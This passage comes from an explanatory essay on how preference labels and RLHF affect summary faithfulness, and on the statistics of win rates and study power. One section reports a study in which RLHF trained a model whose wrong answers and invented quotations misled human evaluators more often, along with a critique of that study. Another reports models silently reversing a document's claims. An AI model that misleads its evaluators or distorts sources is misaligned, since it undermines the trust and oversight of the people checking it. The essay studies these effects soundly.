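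The same gap appears in one of Liu and colleagues' examples, about a footballer injured in a collision. GPT-3's summary added that television pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty. The reference doesn't mention pundits, so the ACU score would be the same whether the article had reported their views or the model had made them up. This matters when researchers treat ACU scores as a measure of general quality. *PreSumm* (2025), for example, uses them as the gold standard for a model that predicts how well systems will summarise a document. Checking for invented content requires starting from the facts in the model's summary instead, as DecipherPref does.

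### A procedure for labelling faithfulness

These results suggest a way to collect faithfulness labels alongside ordinary preference labels, though no study here has tested the whole procedure.

One group of annotators should choose the better summary, as usual, and a separate group, screened on a trial task, should check the summaries against the source. The2 second group reads the full source and marks every sentence or clause of each summary as supported, unsupported or commentary. They copy out the passage that supports each supported sentence and explain what is wrong with each unsupported one. Subbiah and colleagues required explanations only for sentences marked inconsistent, so an annotator could accept a sentence without looking anything up. If a summary says "six months" and the source says "six weeks", an annotator who has to find a supporting passage will probably come across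 the correct figure. This takes time. Annotators in Krishna and colleagues' planted-error test needed a median of 41 seconds per clause, or about 14 minutes for a summary of 20 clauses.

With both kinds of label, a developer can also find out why an unfaithful summary won. If the second group finds the error in B, the developer can show the false sentence and the source passage to the people who preferred B and ask them to choose again. Those who switch to a faithful summary probably missed the error, while those who stay with B care more about something else. A reviewer should confirm the error first, since annotators can be too quick to believe a sentence is false when someone suggests it is.

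At least three people should check each summary. If each annotator misses 40% of errors and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Real misses are correlated because an error that is hard for one reader to see is usually hard for others too. A confident tone may also make all three less careful. Suppose each annotator misses 10% of the easier half of errors and 70% of the harder half, which is still 40% overall. If their misses are independent within each half, the chance that all three miss a given error rises to about 17%.

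| | One annotator misses | At least two of three miss | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error equally hard | 40% | 35% | 6.4% |
| Half easy, half hard | 40% | 41% | 17% |

A majority vote is a poor way to combine these labels. As the middle column shows, when some errors are harder to spot than others, a majority vote of three annotators can miss as many unfaithful sentences as a single annotator does. It is better to send every sentence that anyone flags to a reviewer, who can dismiss the false alarms.

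The study of short stories gives a rough check on independence. All three sentence annotators caught the error in 14 summaries, and exactly two caught it in 21. If each independently catches a share p of errors, then

$$\frac{p^3}{3p^2(1-p)} = \frac{14}{21}, \quad \text{so } p = \frac{2}{3}$$

At that rate, the two-vote rule should have missed about 12 more unfaithful summaries, but the other two groups found 25. Some of the extra cases may depend on interpretation, but the difference is what one would expect if the annotators tended to overlook the same things.

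The developer can estimate how often all three annotators miss the same error by planting errors in sentences that reviewers have already confirmed. The developer alters some of these sentences and mixes both altered and unaltered ones into the normal work. The share of altered sentences that all three annotators accept estimates their joint miss rate without assuming that they err independently. If they accept 34 out of 200, the rate is 17%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 22%. If the same annotators find 83 genuine errors in the models' summaries, the true number is probably about 100. The unaltered sentences show how often annotators raise false alarms, and a small set of expert labels can help correct the remaining errors.

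The estimated detection rate is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Swapped names would be too easy and would inflate the estimate, as would planting so many errors that annotators start to expect them. It would be better to take mistakes that one group of annotators missed and another caught, such as an insult attributed to the wrong man, and rewrite them to fit new sources.

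## What happens to faithfulness when models are trained on the labels

Preference labels that overlook errors do harm when a model is trained on thousands of them. Ye and colleagues measured how faithful three models' summaries of Reddit posts were before and after RLHF on human preference labels. They compared these with summaries from the same three models trained on labels from automatic metrics. On their main measure, training on human labels made all three models less faithful, while training on metric-based labels made all three more faithful. In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI's labellers had given summaries higher accuracy ratings after RLHF.

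### Preference labels without people

To make the metric-based labels, the model writes two summaries of each document. One comes from beam search, which builds several candidate summaries in parallel and returns the most probable one. The other is either the second most probable candidate from beam search or the result of greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. The two summaries usually share most of their wording.

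Two metrics then score each summary against the source. Suppose the summaries of the library notice are identical except that one has "six weeks" and the other "six months". SBERTScore represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers and finds the closest sentence in the source. It would probably give the two versions nearly the same score, because they are about the same thing. SummaC uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, and should score the "six months" version lower.

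Ye and colleagues keep a pair only if both metrics score the same summary higher. If SBERTScore gives "six months" the higher score, they drop the pair and no wrong label enters the training set. This filter removed 27% to 31% of pairs on Reddit and 29% to 37% on news. If the metrics were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, disagreement on 30% of pairs would mean that each was right 82% of the time and that 95% of the remaining labels were correct. The true share of correct labels is probably lower, because both metrics compare sentences with the source and may both give copied wording higher scores.

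The model then trains on these labels with DPO, which makes the following quantity as large as possible on average:

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l)]\big)$$

Here y_w is the winning summary of document x and y_l is the losing one. The function f is the log probability that the model assigns to a summary, usually measured relative to the model's starting point, and β scales the difference. The formula is the same as the reward model's, with log probabilities in place of scores. In the library example, training makes "six weeks" more likely and "six months" less likely.

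### Faithfulness scores on Reddit posts

Ye and colleagues tested the models with two other metrics. AlignScore splits the source and the summary into pieces, finds the source passage that best supports each piece of the summary, and averages the results. If the two sentences of summary B scored 0.1 and 0.9, its AlignScore would be 0.5. FactCC is a classifier that predicts whether the source supports the summary as a whole. The table gives both scores on a 100-point scale.

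| Model | AlignScore: SFT | RLHF | Metric labels | FactCC: SFT | RLHF | Metric labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 0.4 billion parameters | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 43.2 | 41.5 | 65.6 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 30.9 | 34.1 | 46.0 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 3 billion | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 73.7 | 64.1 | 84.1 |

AlignScore fell after RLHF for every model, but FactCC rose 3.2 points for GPT-J. If Ye and colleagues scored all 6,553 posts in the test set, that rise is about four standard errors, so the choice of posts is unlikely to explain it. Which model declined most also depends on the metric. BART lost 11.8 points on AlignScore and 1.7 on FactCC, while LLaMA lost 1.2 on AlignScore and 9.6 on FactCC. Before RLHF, GPT-J and LLaMA were 2 points apart on AlignScore and 43 apart on FactCC. At least one of the metrics must be affected by something besides faithfulness, perhaps writing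 style.

Training on the metric-based labels raised both scores for all three models and for a fourth, a small DeepSeek reasoning model that had no RLHF version. But the test favours these labels, because SummaC, AlignScore and FactCC all rely on entailment, and training that raises one will tend to raise the others even where the metrics are wrong. The team's other checks used ChatGPT instead of human readers, and they showed more error-free summaries after the metric-based training.

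Some automatic labels also lowered AlignScore. Training LLaMA on labels that always favor the beam-search summary lowered its score from 91.4 to 86.4, a larger drop than RLHF caused. Labels from SummaC alone lowered the DeepSeek model's score from 89.1 to 85.6 on one type of pair. With pairs of beam-search summaries, the agreement filter raised LLaMA's score from 91.8 to 93.5 but lowered GPT-J's from 95.6 to 93.7.

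The models trained on human labels and those trained on metric labels also differ in their training algorithm and in the summaries they learned from. The RLHF models learned through a reward model from pairs of summaries written by people and other models, while the metric-trained models learned through DPO from pairs of their own near-identical summaries. When Ye and colleagues trained BART on news with metric-based labels, it scored 86.6 on AlignScore with pairs of very similar summaries but only 72.0 with pairs of dissimilar ones. That 14.6-point difference is larger than BART's loss under RLHF on Reddit, so the table can't show how much of that loss came from the human labels.

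### Why accuracy ratings rose in 2020

The simplest explanation is that the models and training runs were different. OpenAI used about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for its 6.7-billion-parameter model alone. Ye and colleagues trained the much smaller BART with a public software library, and took their RLHF version of GPT-J from another group, so it may not have started from the SFT model in the table. The "SFT" version of LLaMA was Meta's released model, which had no summarisation training and had already gone through Meta's RLHF.

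A reward model's errors can also do more harm in some training runs than in others. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the SFT model. Labellers liked the summaries more at first, but with further training the reward model's predictions diverged from labellers' choices, and eventually people least liked the summaries it scored highest. Too much training against a reward model could therefore make summaries less faithful even if the labels had rewarded faithfulness. The RLHF models in the newer comparison had not collapsed, though, since ChatGPT preferred their summaries overall to those of the metric-trained models.

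Longer summaries give a model more chances to make a mistake. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, a summary with three claims is entirely faithful 86% of the time, and one with four claims 81% of the time. RLHF on the Reddit labels tends to lengthen summaries. The added length would lower FactCC scores more directly than AlignScore scores, because AlignScore averages over pieces of the summary.

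Automatic metrics may also penalise paraphrase, because a copied sentence nearly always scores high and a faithful rewording may not. OpenAI's RLHF model copied slightly less than its SFT model. If length and paraphrase were the main reasons for the fall in AlignScore, OpenAI's own RLHF summaries should also do badly on automatic metrics.

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues ran an entailment classifier on the summaries that OpenAI had published from its larger RLHF model. The classifier accepted 94.6% of them, compared with 94.1% for a supervised model that Roit and colleagues had trained on the same Reddit data. A metric based on question answering also gave the two nearly equal scores, 74.2 and 74.3. OpenAI's summaries were longer, at about 37 words against 28, and reused less of the post.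 The supervised model was a different, larger model, so these figures don't measure what RLHF changed. They do suggest that training on the Reddit labels need not produce unfaithful summaries, and that differences between training runs are the most likely explanation for much of the conflict between results.

The ratings alone can't rule out the remaining possibility, that the 2020 labellers missed errors. If RLHF had made mistakes harder to spot, accuracy ratings could have risen while accuracy stayed the same or fell.

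### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

The best-known evidence that RLHF can hide errors in this way comes from question answering. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

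The researchers trained the model with two reward models, one built for the task and one based on general chatbot preferences. Evaluators accepted more answers after RLHF in both cases, by 6.0 and 9.4 points, although the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions the model got wrong before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards with the task-specific reward. With the general reward, acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations were more convincing. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people much less often.

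In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with this experiment. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The training code also cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, which left the model with little to do except guess and sound convincing.

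Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would still have accepted more wrong answers. The original result still shows that a model trained to be persuasive can mislead people under time pressure, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

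The question-answering study's result is hard to apply to summaries of Reddit posts, because OpenAI's reward models were given the whole post and its labellers were checking texts a tenth as long. The study's conditions look more like those of a labeller who has to summarise a long report without time to read it.

### Changing which summary wins

A cleaner test of labels would keep the model and the algorithm the same and change only which summaries win. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, which studied documents that contradict what a model has learned. They wrote matching pairs of documents, one with a claim that the models accept and the other with the opposite claim, such as health misinformation. A faithful summary reports the claim in either case, and may add a separate note of disagreement. The gap is the difference between the faithfulness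 rates for the two kinds of document.

The gap grew most during DPO on general preference data. In one 70-billion-parameter model, it rose from 4.2 points after SFT to 31.2 after DPO. On sensitive topics, the share of summaries that silently reversed the document's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues then rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of the unwelcome documents were preferred, and reran only the DPO stage. This cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. In a similar run, the gap was 9.7 points after SFT, so the new labels seem to have removed most of what DPO had added.

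The documents were deliberately provocative, a language model did the scoring, and the preference data covered much more than summaries. Still, the experiment is the most direct evidence that labels can make a model less faithful, and that changing them can reverse much of the effect. The reward model from the same training project usually scored the faithful response higher, in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics but only 78.6% on safety topics. Raters can prefer faithful responses and still choose a less faithful one when they have another strong reason to.

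### Rewarding entailment directly

Roit and colleagues skipped preference labels and used an entailment classifier as the reward. They started from a T5 language model with 11 billion parameters, trained on BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. The model wrote a summary y of an article x and received

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x,y) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y \mid x)}$$

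The last term is the same kind of penalty that OpenAI used to keep a policy near its SFT model. Roit and colleagues tried a weak penalty (α = 0.1) and a stronger one (α = 0.2), with different sampling settings. Three people then judged each of 100 summaries from every system and answered "no" to a question if they saw even a slight fault.

| | Supported by the article | Covers the important points | Concise | Average length in words |
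|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Entailment reward, stronger penalty | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weak penalty | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

The share of faithful summaries doubled with the weak penalty. The published margins of about 5.6 points were calculated as if the 300 ratings were independent, although they cover only 100 summaries. The gain would still be clear with margins of 10 points. This is better evidence than the AlignScore results that training on an automatic measure can help, because human raters confirmed the gain. It also shows that such a measure can greatly overstate faithfulness, since the classifier accepted 94.7% of the summaries from the weak-penalty model, while human raters accepted 56.6%. Many of the errors the classifier missed were names, numbers or job titles that the article didn't mention.

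Training also made the summaries less detailed. Roit and colleagues looked at 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict had changed during training, nearly always from unfaithful to faithful. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer. For example, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. A later version of another summary omitted the arrest of two people on suspicion of manslaughter. A much smaller model went further, raising its reward by writing summaries half as long as the references.

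Raters thought the large model's summaries covered the important points better than before, so the lost details may often have been minor or wrong. The supervised model had learned from poor reference summaries, only 23.6% of which raters found fully supported. Summaries written by experts can cause the same problem. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a LLaMA model on clinicians' summaries nearly doubled its hallucinations, to 57. Training on preference pairs from a hallucination detector brought the count down to 15. An SFT model is therefore a poor baseline for faithfulness if its reference summaries contain information that isn't in the source.

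### Specialised metrics and general judges

A reward model for general preferences has to balance many qualities, while a metric can specialise in one. The comparison closest to faithfulness in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) uses 7,793 news summaries in several languages, with human judgements of whether the article supports each one. A metric trained on judgements of this kind correlated with the human judgements at 0.59. Large language models prompted with the annotators' instructions reached 0.50 at best, even when they could reason at length first.

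Two of those reasoning models agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while human raters agreed on 73%. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the models rely on similar features of the text. Agreement between models, like agreement between annotators, is weak evidence of accuracy.

The advantage of specialised metrics has limits. The metric that did best was trained on the same dataset, and a general entailment model without that training did worse than the prompted language models. Gehrmann also cites work in which language models did better on similar tests. The experiment used prompted judges, so it didn't test a reward model trained on choices between summaries, like OpenAI's. The experiment supports using a specialised metric for faithfulness when a developer has human judgements to train it on, and preference labels for the other qualities.

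A metric also becomes less informative once a model has trained on it, because the model can learn to exploit the metric's mistakes. Ye and colleagues tested their models with metrics other than the ones that produced the labels, but related metrics can make the same mistakes. Having people check a few hundred summaries would be a stronger safeguard.

### When a less faithful summary is the better choice

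Readers may have good reasons to accept some loss of faithfulness. A summariser can achieve perfect faithfulness by copying one sentence. Summary C of the library notice contains no errors, but someone with a book to return would not learn from it where to take the book. ChatGPT's main reason for preferring the RLHF summaries to the metric-trained ones was that they had more detail. Ye and colleagues accept that the right balance between faithfulness and style depends on what the summary is for.

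Suppose one summary has five facts, each with a 95% chance of being right, and another has three, each with a 99% chance. On average, the longer summary gives the reader 1.78 more true facts and 0.22 more false ones. The reader is better off with the longer summary unless a false fact does more than eight times as much harm as a true fact does good. Someone skimming Reddit posts would probably choose the longer summary. A doctor reading a patient's notes should choose the shorter one, as long as it doesn't leave out something vital.

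This argument applies only to labellers who saw an error and judged the summary more useful anyway. Those who missed the error thought they were getting five true facts. The argument also holds only if the labellers' priorities match those of the eventual readers. A reward model trained on choices about Reddit posts will penalise errors just as lightly in medical notes, where a false fact does far more harm.

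## How the number of prompts limits what a win rate can show

Ye and colleagues also had ChatGPT choose between their models' summaries and rival summaries of 500 documents from each dataset. Their metric-trained LLaMA won 39.2% of its comparisons with the RLHF version on Reddit posts, and their BART won 51.4% against SFT on news. They give no error bars, but a reader can use little more than the number of documents to work out whether another 500 might have reversed either result.

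### The standard error of a win rate

Give each document a score of 1 if the judge prefers the new model's summary and 0 if not. The win rate is the average score. If the true win rate is p, a score lies 1 − p above it with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The variance of one score, meaning its average squared distance from p, is therefore

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of n scores has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

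$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Miller gives the same formula for questions scored as right or wrong. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, or 0.98/√n when p is 0.5.

| Prompts | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval extends |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 points | ± 19.6 points |
| 80 | 5.6 | ± 11.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ± 9.8 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ± 4.4 |
| 805 | 1.8 | ± 3.5 |

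Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many prompts. The win rate has less effect on the width. The standard error at a win rate of 70% is 92% of its value at 50%, though at 90% it falls to 60%. This kind of interval is unreliable with a few dozen prompts or a win rate near 0% or 100%, and other kinds work better.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the shared passages, the standard error of one model's score tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about the same as for 1,000 unrelated questions. A set of 500 news articles that covers 50 events ten times each would have the same problem, as would 500 judgements of 50 articles.

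### How many prompts a given gain needs

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty of a finished study. Before starting a study, an experimenter needs to know its power, which is the chance of detecting a gain of a given size. In the usual test, the experimenter concludes that two models differ when the observed win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the models are equal, this happens 5% of the time.

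Suppose the true win rate is 60%. Observed win rates will scatter around 60%, and about 80% of them will be higher than the point 0.8416 standard errors below it. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the test's upper threshold:

$$0.5 + \frac{0.98}{\sqrt n} = p - 0.8416\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Solving for n gives

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.8416\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

With p = 0.6, the fraction is 1.392/0.1, or 13.92, and its square is about 194. For 90% power, 1.2816 replaces 0.8416.

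| True win rate | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | 4,904 | 6,563 |

Detecting a two-point lead takes about 25 times as many prompts as detecting a ten-point lead. Miller suggests that a new evaluation should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a three-point difference between two models' average scores. That example uses graded scores from models that tend to score low on the same questions, so the difference between their scores on each question has a variance of only 1/9. A choice between two near-equal summaries has a variance of 1/4, so detecting a win rate of 53% takes 2,178 prompts.

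Few published studies plan their sample this way. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested whether language models favour their own answers when they judge medical advice, is an exception. It calculated that detecting a 65% win rate for a judge's own answers with 90% power would take about 114 observations, and it used 620 questions and 200 longer conversations. Both samples were more than large enough to detect an effect of that size, but if a judge actually preferred its own answers 55% of the time, a test with 200 conversations would detect that preference less than a third of the time.

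In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' replies. Among the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes, excluding ties, the median lead over an even split was 32 percentage points, which would take 26 votes to detect with 90% power. Six pairs (17.6%) were within 10 points of an even split. Their median lead was 7.2 points, which would take 506 votes to detect. A developer comparing a model with its previous version is more likely to face a gap this small than one of 32 points.

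Lee argues that carefully chosen prompts can make differences easier to detect, and found that win rates varied less between prompts on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, than on Chatbot Arena. But when each prompt gets one judgement, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) however much the prompts differ. Better prompts then help only if they produce a bigger lead, and in Lee's data the median lead was slightly smaller on MT-Bench, at 28.5 points. The medians for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena cover different sets of models, so comparing them doesn't settle whether the choice of prompts affects the lead. A developer could still choose documents on which two summarisers tend to differ, but the resulting win rate would hold only for such documents.

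Lee also recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the lead and, from that, the sample needed. In one example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies a full study of about 731 judgements. But the interval for this pilot runs from 42% to 70%, so the true win rate could be 70%, for which Lee's formula requires only 66 judgements, or 50%, for which no number would be enough. It is safer to decide what lead would be worth having and plan for that. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, likewise warn against computing a study's power from its own result, because this only restates how significant the result was.

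### The sample sizes of 2019

Card and colleagues examined human evaluations from EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language processing. From 41 papers, they collected 117 comparisons between a new model and the best rival. In 69% of the comparisons, people rated 100 or fewer items, and in only 18% did they rate more than 200. For about a third of the experiments, the number of ratings per item was missing from the paper.

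These evaluations used rating scales, so the formula for win rates doesn't apply directly. Card and colleagues instead estimated power by simulation. They took realistic amounts of variation between items and between raters from several large datasets, simulated many studies with a known difference between the models, and counted how often a test detected it. The most common design had three raters and 100 items. With the variation typical of most of their datasets, this design had adequate power only if the models differed by at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even with unusually low variation, detecting a difference of 0.2 points would have required ten or more raters per item.

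A study of win rates on 100 prompts has 80% power only when the true win rate is about 64% or higher. A win rate that high was a big improvement for a single paper by 2020 standards, and Card and colleagues note that most improvements on established benchmarks were small.

### Why a significant result from a small study overstates the gain

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. If a new summariser has a true win rate of 55% and is tested on 100 documents, its win is significant only if judges prefer it on at least 60, a lead of at least ten points over an even split. The true lead is five points, so every significant win overstates it by a factor of two or more.

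Suppose the true win rate is 55% and a study needs a win rate of at least 60% on 100 documents to reach significance. Under the binomial distribution, 18% of such studies will reach that threshold. Their average win rate is 62.2%, a lead of 12.2 points when the true lead is 5. With 783 documents, the threshold falls to 53.5%. Most studies now reach it because it is below the true win rate, and the average significant win rate is 55.6%.

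Card and colleagues found the same pattern for classifier accuracy. In their example, one model is two percentage points more accurate than another, and the two agree on 90% of items. A test on 500 items has about 25% power, and significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

When a test has very low power, a significant result may favor the wrong model. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) repeats a calculation by Gelman and Carlin for a study with 6% power, in which significant results exaggerated the effect by a factor of 9.7 and pointed in the wrong direction 24% of the time. A test on 100 prompts has about that power when the true win rate is a little over 51%. The guide also describes how medical researchers tend to use the inflated effect to plan a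 larger trial, which is still too small and finds no effect. A developer who relies on an impressive pilot could make the same mistake.

If journals and conferences favour significant results, small published studies should report bigger gains than large ones. Card and colleagues found a slight tendency of this kind in their 2019 sample (a rank correlation of −0.07), but it could easily be due to chance. So the sample doesn't show that selective publication inflated these results.

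Choosing the best of several models similarly inflates its measured win rate, even without a significance test. If ten versions of a summariser each have a true win rate of 50%, and a developer tests each on a separate set of 100 documents, the best will score about 57.7% on average. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation on 14 leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a subset of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how much higher the winner scored on the subset than on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess to the full number of tasks and subtracted it from the leader's score.

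On AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts, the correction was small, lowering the score from 77.83 to 77.29. On two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, it was 3.1 and 3.9 points. Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The gap between the winner's two scores averaged 2.38 points across the benchmarks, and the correction reduced it to 0.73. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, just as halving the width of a confidence interval does. A developer who picks the best training run on one set of prompts can avoid this inflation by measuring the run's win rate on another set.

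### Nineteen win rates from 500 documents each

The table shows how often ChatGPT preferred summaries from Ye and colleagues' metric-trained models to each alternative. The last column is for models trained on labels that always favour the beam-search summary. An asterisk marks a result too close to 50% to distinguish from a tie.

| Dataset and model | Against SFT | Against RLHF | Against beam-search labels |
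|---|---|---|---|
| News, BART | 51.4%* | | 52.0%* |
| News, GPT-J | 44.2% | | 80.0% |
| News, LLaMA | 42.0% | | 54.0%* |
| News, DeepSeek | 39.0% | | 52.4%* |
| Reddit, BART | 47.2%* | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| Reddit, GPT-J | 46.8%* | 42.8% | 61.6% |
| Reddit, LLaMA | 43.4% | 39.2% | 74.6% |
| Reddit, DeepSeek | 40.8% | | 58.6% |

For 500 documents and a true win rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/500), or 2.24 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 4.4 points, so the test can't distinguish a win rate between about 45.6% and 54.4% from a tie. Six of the 19 win rates are in that range.

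The other 13 results are fairly consistent. The metric-trained summaries clearly lost to SFT summaries in five of eight comparisons and to RLHF summaries in all three, and they clearly beat summaries from models trained on beam-search labels in five of eight. Ye and colleagues report that ChatGPT rated their summaries above this last group but below the SFT and RLHF summaries. That is right overall, though about a third of the individual comparisons had no clear winner.

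An asterisk doesn't mean that two models are equally good. The interval for BART against SFT on Reddit runs from 42.8% to 51.6%, so the metric-trained version could be seven points below parity. If the true win rate were 47%, a test on 500 documents would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Lee likewise says of human evaluations in general that an inconclusive result often means the study was too small.

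This calculation ignores ties and multiple comparisons. ChatGPT had to answer A or B, even when it detected no difference between them. If it detected no difference on 30% of documents and picked at random there, a model that won 60% of the remaining documents would have a win rate of 57%. Forced choices therefore make models look more alike than they would if the judge could declare a tie.

If every pair of models were equal, 19 tests at the 5% level would still produce about one false positive on average. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With this correction, win rates between 43.3% and 56.7% are not significantly different from 50%, and that range includes three more results (44.2%, 43.4% and 54.8%). The other ten are still significant, including all three losses to RLHF. Corrections matter more when models are close together.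 In one public leaderboard that *evalci* analyses, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not significant after correction.

### Labels that flip at random

So far, the calculations have taken every label at face value. Now suppose that on a share p of documents the new model's summary is the one a careful labeller would choose, but actual labellers record the opposite choice at random at a rate e. They might misread a sentence or click the wrong button. The new model then wins in two ways: it deserves to and the label is right, or it doesn't and the label is wrong. The expected win rate is

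$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

If 20% of labels are flipped, a true win rate of 60% becomes 56% (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6). The standard error hardly changes, but the lead over 50% that the study has to detect shrinks from ten points to six.

| Labels flipped | A true 60% appears as | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 194 |
| 10% | 58% | 305 |
| 20% | 56% | 543 |
| 30% | 54% | 1,225 |
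| 40% | 52% | 4,904 |

Agreement between labellers shows roughly where a real study falls in this table. If two labellers flip independently at rate e, they are both right or both wrong, and so agree, with probability (1 − e)² + e². After the usual correction for chance, their agreement is (1 − 2e)². Flips multiply the lead by 1 − 2e, and the number of prompts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so it grows by a factor of about one divided by the corrected agreement.

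OpenAI's Reddit labellers had a corrected agreement of 0.44. At that level, detecting the lead would take about 440 prompts instead of 194. When both summaries came from the larger RLHF model, agreement fell to 0.21, and detecting the same true lead would take about 930 prompts. These figures are rough because labellers disagree more on close pairs than on easy ones, and some of their disagreement reflects differences in taste. Still, evaluations probably need more prompts as summaries improve, because the leads get smaller and the labels get noisier.

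As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, random flips pull the win rate towards 50% but never past it. In a large enough study, the right winner will therefore still come out ahead, but by less than its true lead. An experimenter who knows the flip rate e can recover the true win rate from the observed rate q as (q − e)/(1 − 2e). For example, if q = 56% and e = 20%, the true win rate is 60%, with an interval 1.7 times as wide as the one around q.

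### A shared preference for fluent errors

Labellers who overlook errors in fluent summaries don't flip labels at random, because most of their mistakes favour the same model. Let a be the share of documents on which the new model should lose but labellers choose it anyway, out of all those it should lose, and let b be the corresponding rate of mistakes against it. Then

$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

When a and b are equal, this is the formula for random flips. When they differ, the measured win rate can fall on the opposite side of 50% from the true one. In the invented comparison earlier, careful readers preferred one model on 48% of documents, but labellers preferred it on 54% because they missed half of its errors. Here p is 48%, a is 11.5% and b is zero. This one-sided error rate is enough to reverse the result, whereas random errors would not reverse it even at a rate of 40%.

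With more documents, the test is more likely to declare the worse model a significant winner. The table gives the chance of this happening and the typical distance between the observed win rate and the careful readers' 48%, counting both bias and noise.

| Documents | Typical total error | Worse model wins significantly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points | 13% |
| 500 | 6.4 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 73% |
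| 10,000 | 6.0 | over 99.9% |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error, so with a bias of six points it can never fall below six points. Increasing the sample from 500 documents to 10,000 reduces the error by less than half a point. If the developer instead kept 500 documents and paid for checking that halved the bias, the error would fall from 6.4 points to 3.7. Once the study has about 270 documents, the 95% margin of error is smaller than the original bias, and money for further documents would probably do more good if spent on better labels.

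The losses to RLHF in Ye and colleagues' comparisons may be a real example of this kind of steady preference. AlignScore rated their LLaMA's Reddit summaries as more faithful than the RLHF version's, yet ChatGPT preferred their LLaMA's summaries only 39.2% of the time. With 50,000 documents instead of 500, the win rate would probably still be close to 39%, but the interval around it would shrink from about four points on each side to 0.4. The extra documents would not show whether ChatGPT failed to detect errors in the RLHF summaries or detected them but gave more weight to the added detail. Having people check the faithfulness of both summaries for the original 500 documents would help distinguish between these explanations.

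## Four alignment studies of 2026 and the uncertainty they report

Ye and colleagues printed their win rates without error bars. Four studies from 2026 report error bars for methods that use preference data to train or instruct language models. They test the models on general questions instead of summaries, but the same statistics apply to any win rate. Each error bar accounts for some sources of chance but not others, so a reader has to know which ones before relying on it.

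### A lead between two shares of one vote

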